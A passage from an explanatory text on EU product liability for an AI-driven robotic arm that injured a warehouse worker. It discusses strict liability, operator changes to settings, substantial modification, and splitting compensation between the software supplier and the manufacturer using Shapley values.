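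Under strict liability, Birch has to compensate the worker if the arm was defective, even if premises two and three are false, for example because the data were fine but the policy had a programming error. The argument is therefore not necessary for liability, and without the premise about care it is not sufficient for blame.

Part of the trouble is that "answerable" can mean that a party must explain what happened, must pay, or deserves blame. Birch must explain its arm's behaviour to the authorities and pay the worker, whether or not Birch was careless. A laboratory may be the only party that can explain why its arms never slowed down, yet owe the worker nothing and deserve no blame.

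### When the operator changed the settings

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not decrease because someone else also contributed to the accident. So although Birch would like to blame Cedar, it would have to pay in full if its arm was defective. It could then try to recover money from Cedar under national law.

Cedar's change may still help Birch to argue that the arm was not defective, since defectiveness under the directive depends on the safety people can expect in reasonably foreseeable use. But the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse as well, which it describes as the result of "readily predictable human behaviour". A warehouse will quite predictably adjust a camera system that keeps stopping the work. Birch could have locked the setting, or made the arm move slowly whenever the watched area was too small.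 Birch's position would be much stronger if it had locked the setting and Cedar had broken the lock.

The worker's own conduct, by contrast, could lead the court to reduce or refuse her compensation, for example if she had climbed over a barrier and ignored an alarm. Leaning in to straighten a crate, when her employer had arranged the station that way, is much weaker evidence of fault.

Cedar's position would also change if it had trained the policy further on recordings from its own warehouse. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, a modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures. If Birch had invited its customers to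 train the arm on their own data, it would have foreseen the training and would probably remain responsible for the result.

### Dividing the bill

If the court sets the compensation at €120,000 and finds both Alder and Birch liable, the worker can collect the whole sum from either. If Birch pays, it may seek a contribution from Alder under national law, and the training data could make a large difference to how much it recovers.

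The retraining results can be used as one way to divide the bill. Removing Alder's fast passes lowers the rate of full-speed passes by 10 percentage points if they are removed first, and by 40 if they are removed after Birch's. Removing Birch's lowers it by 15 points if they are removed first, and by 45 if they are removed after Alder's. The *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result, averages over the possible orders and gives 25 points to Alder and 30 to Birch, which add up to the full drop of 55. In the same proportion, Alder would pay about €54,500 and Birch about €65,500.

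The directive does not prescribe this or any other formula. The calculation measures the effect of the data, but a court might care more about who was careless and put most of the cost on Birch, whose operators rushed past colleagues with a dangerous arm. Exact calculation also becomes impractical as the supply chain grows. Engineers would have to consider every combination of 41 datasets, more than two trillion in all, to give Birch and each of the 40 laboratories a separate share, though they could estimate the shares from a sample of combinations.

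A contract can make the calculation irrelevant. If Alder was a small enterprise when it put its policy on the market, and Birch had agreed to waive its right to a contribution, Birch must bear the whole cost. This protects small software firms from claims that could ruin them. It also gives Birch more reason to examine Alder's recordings before it builds the arm.
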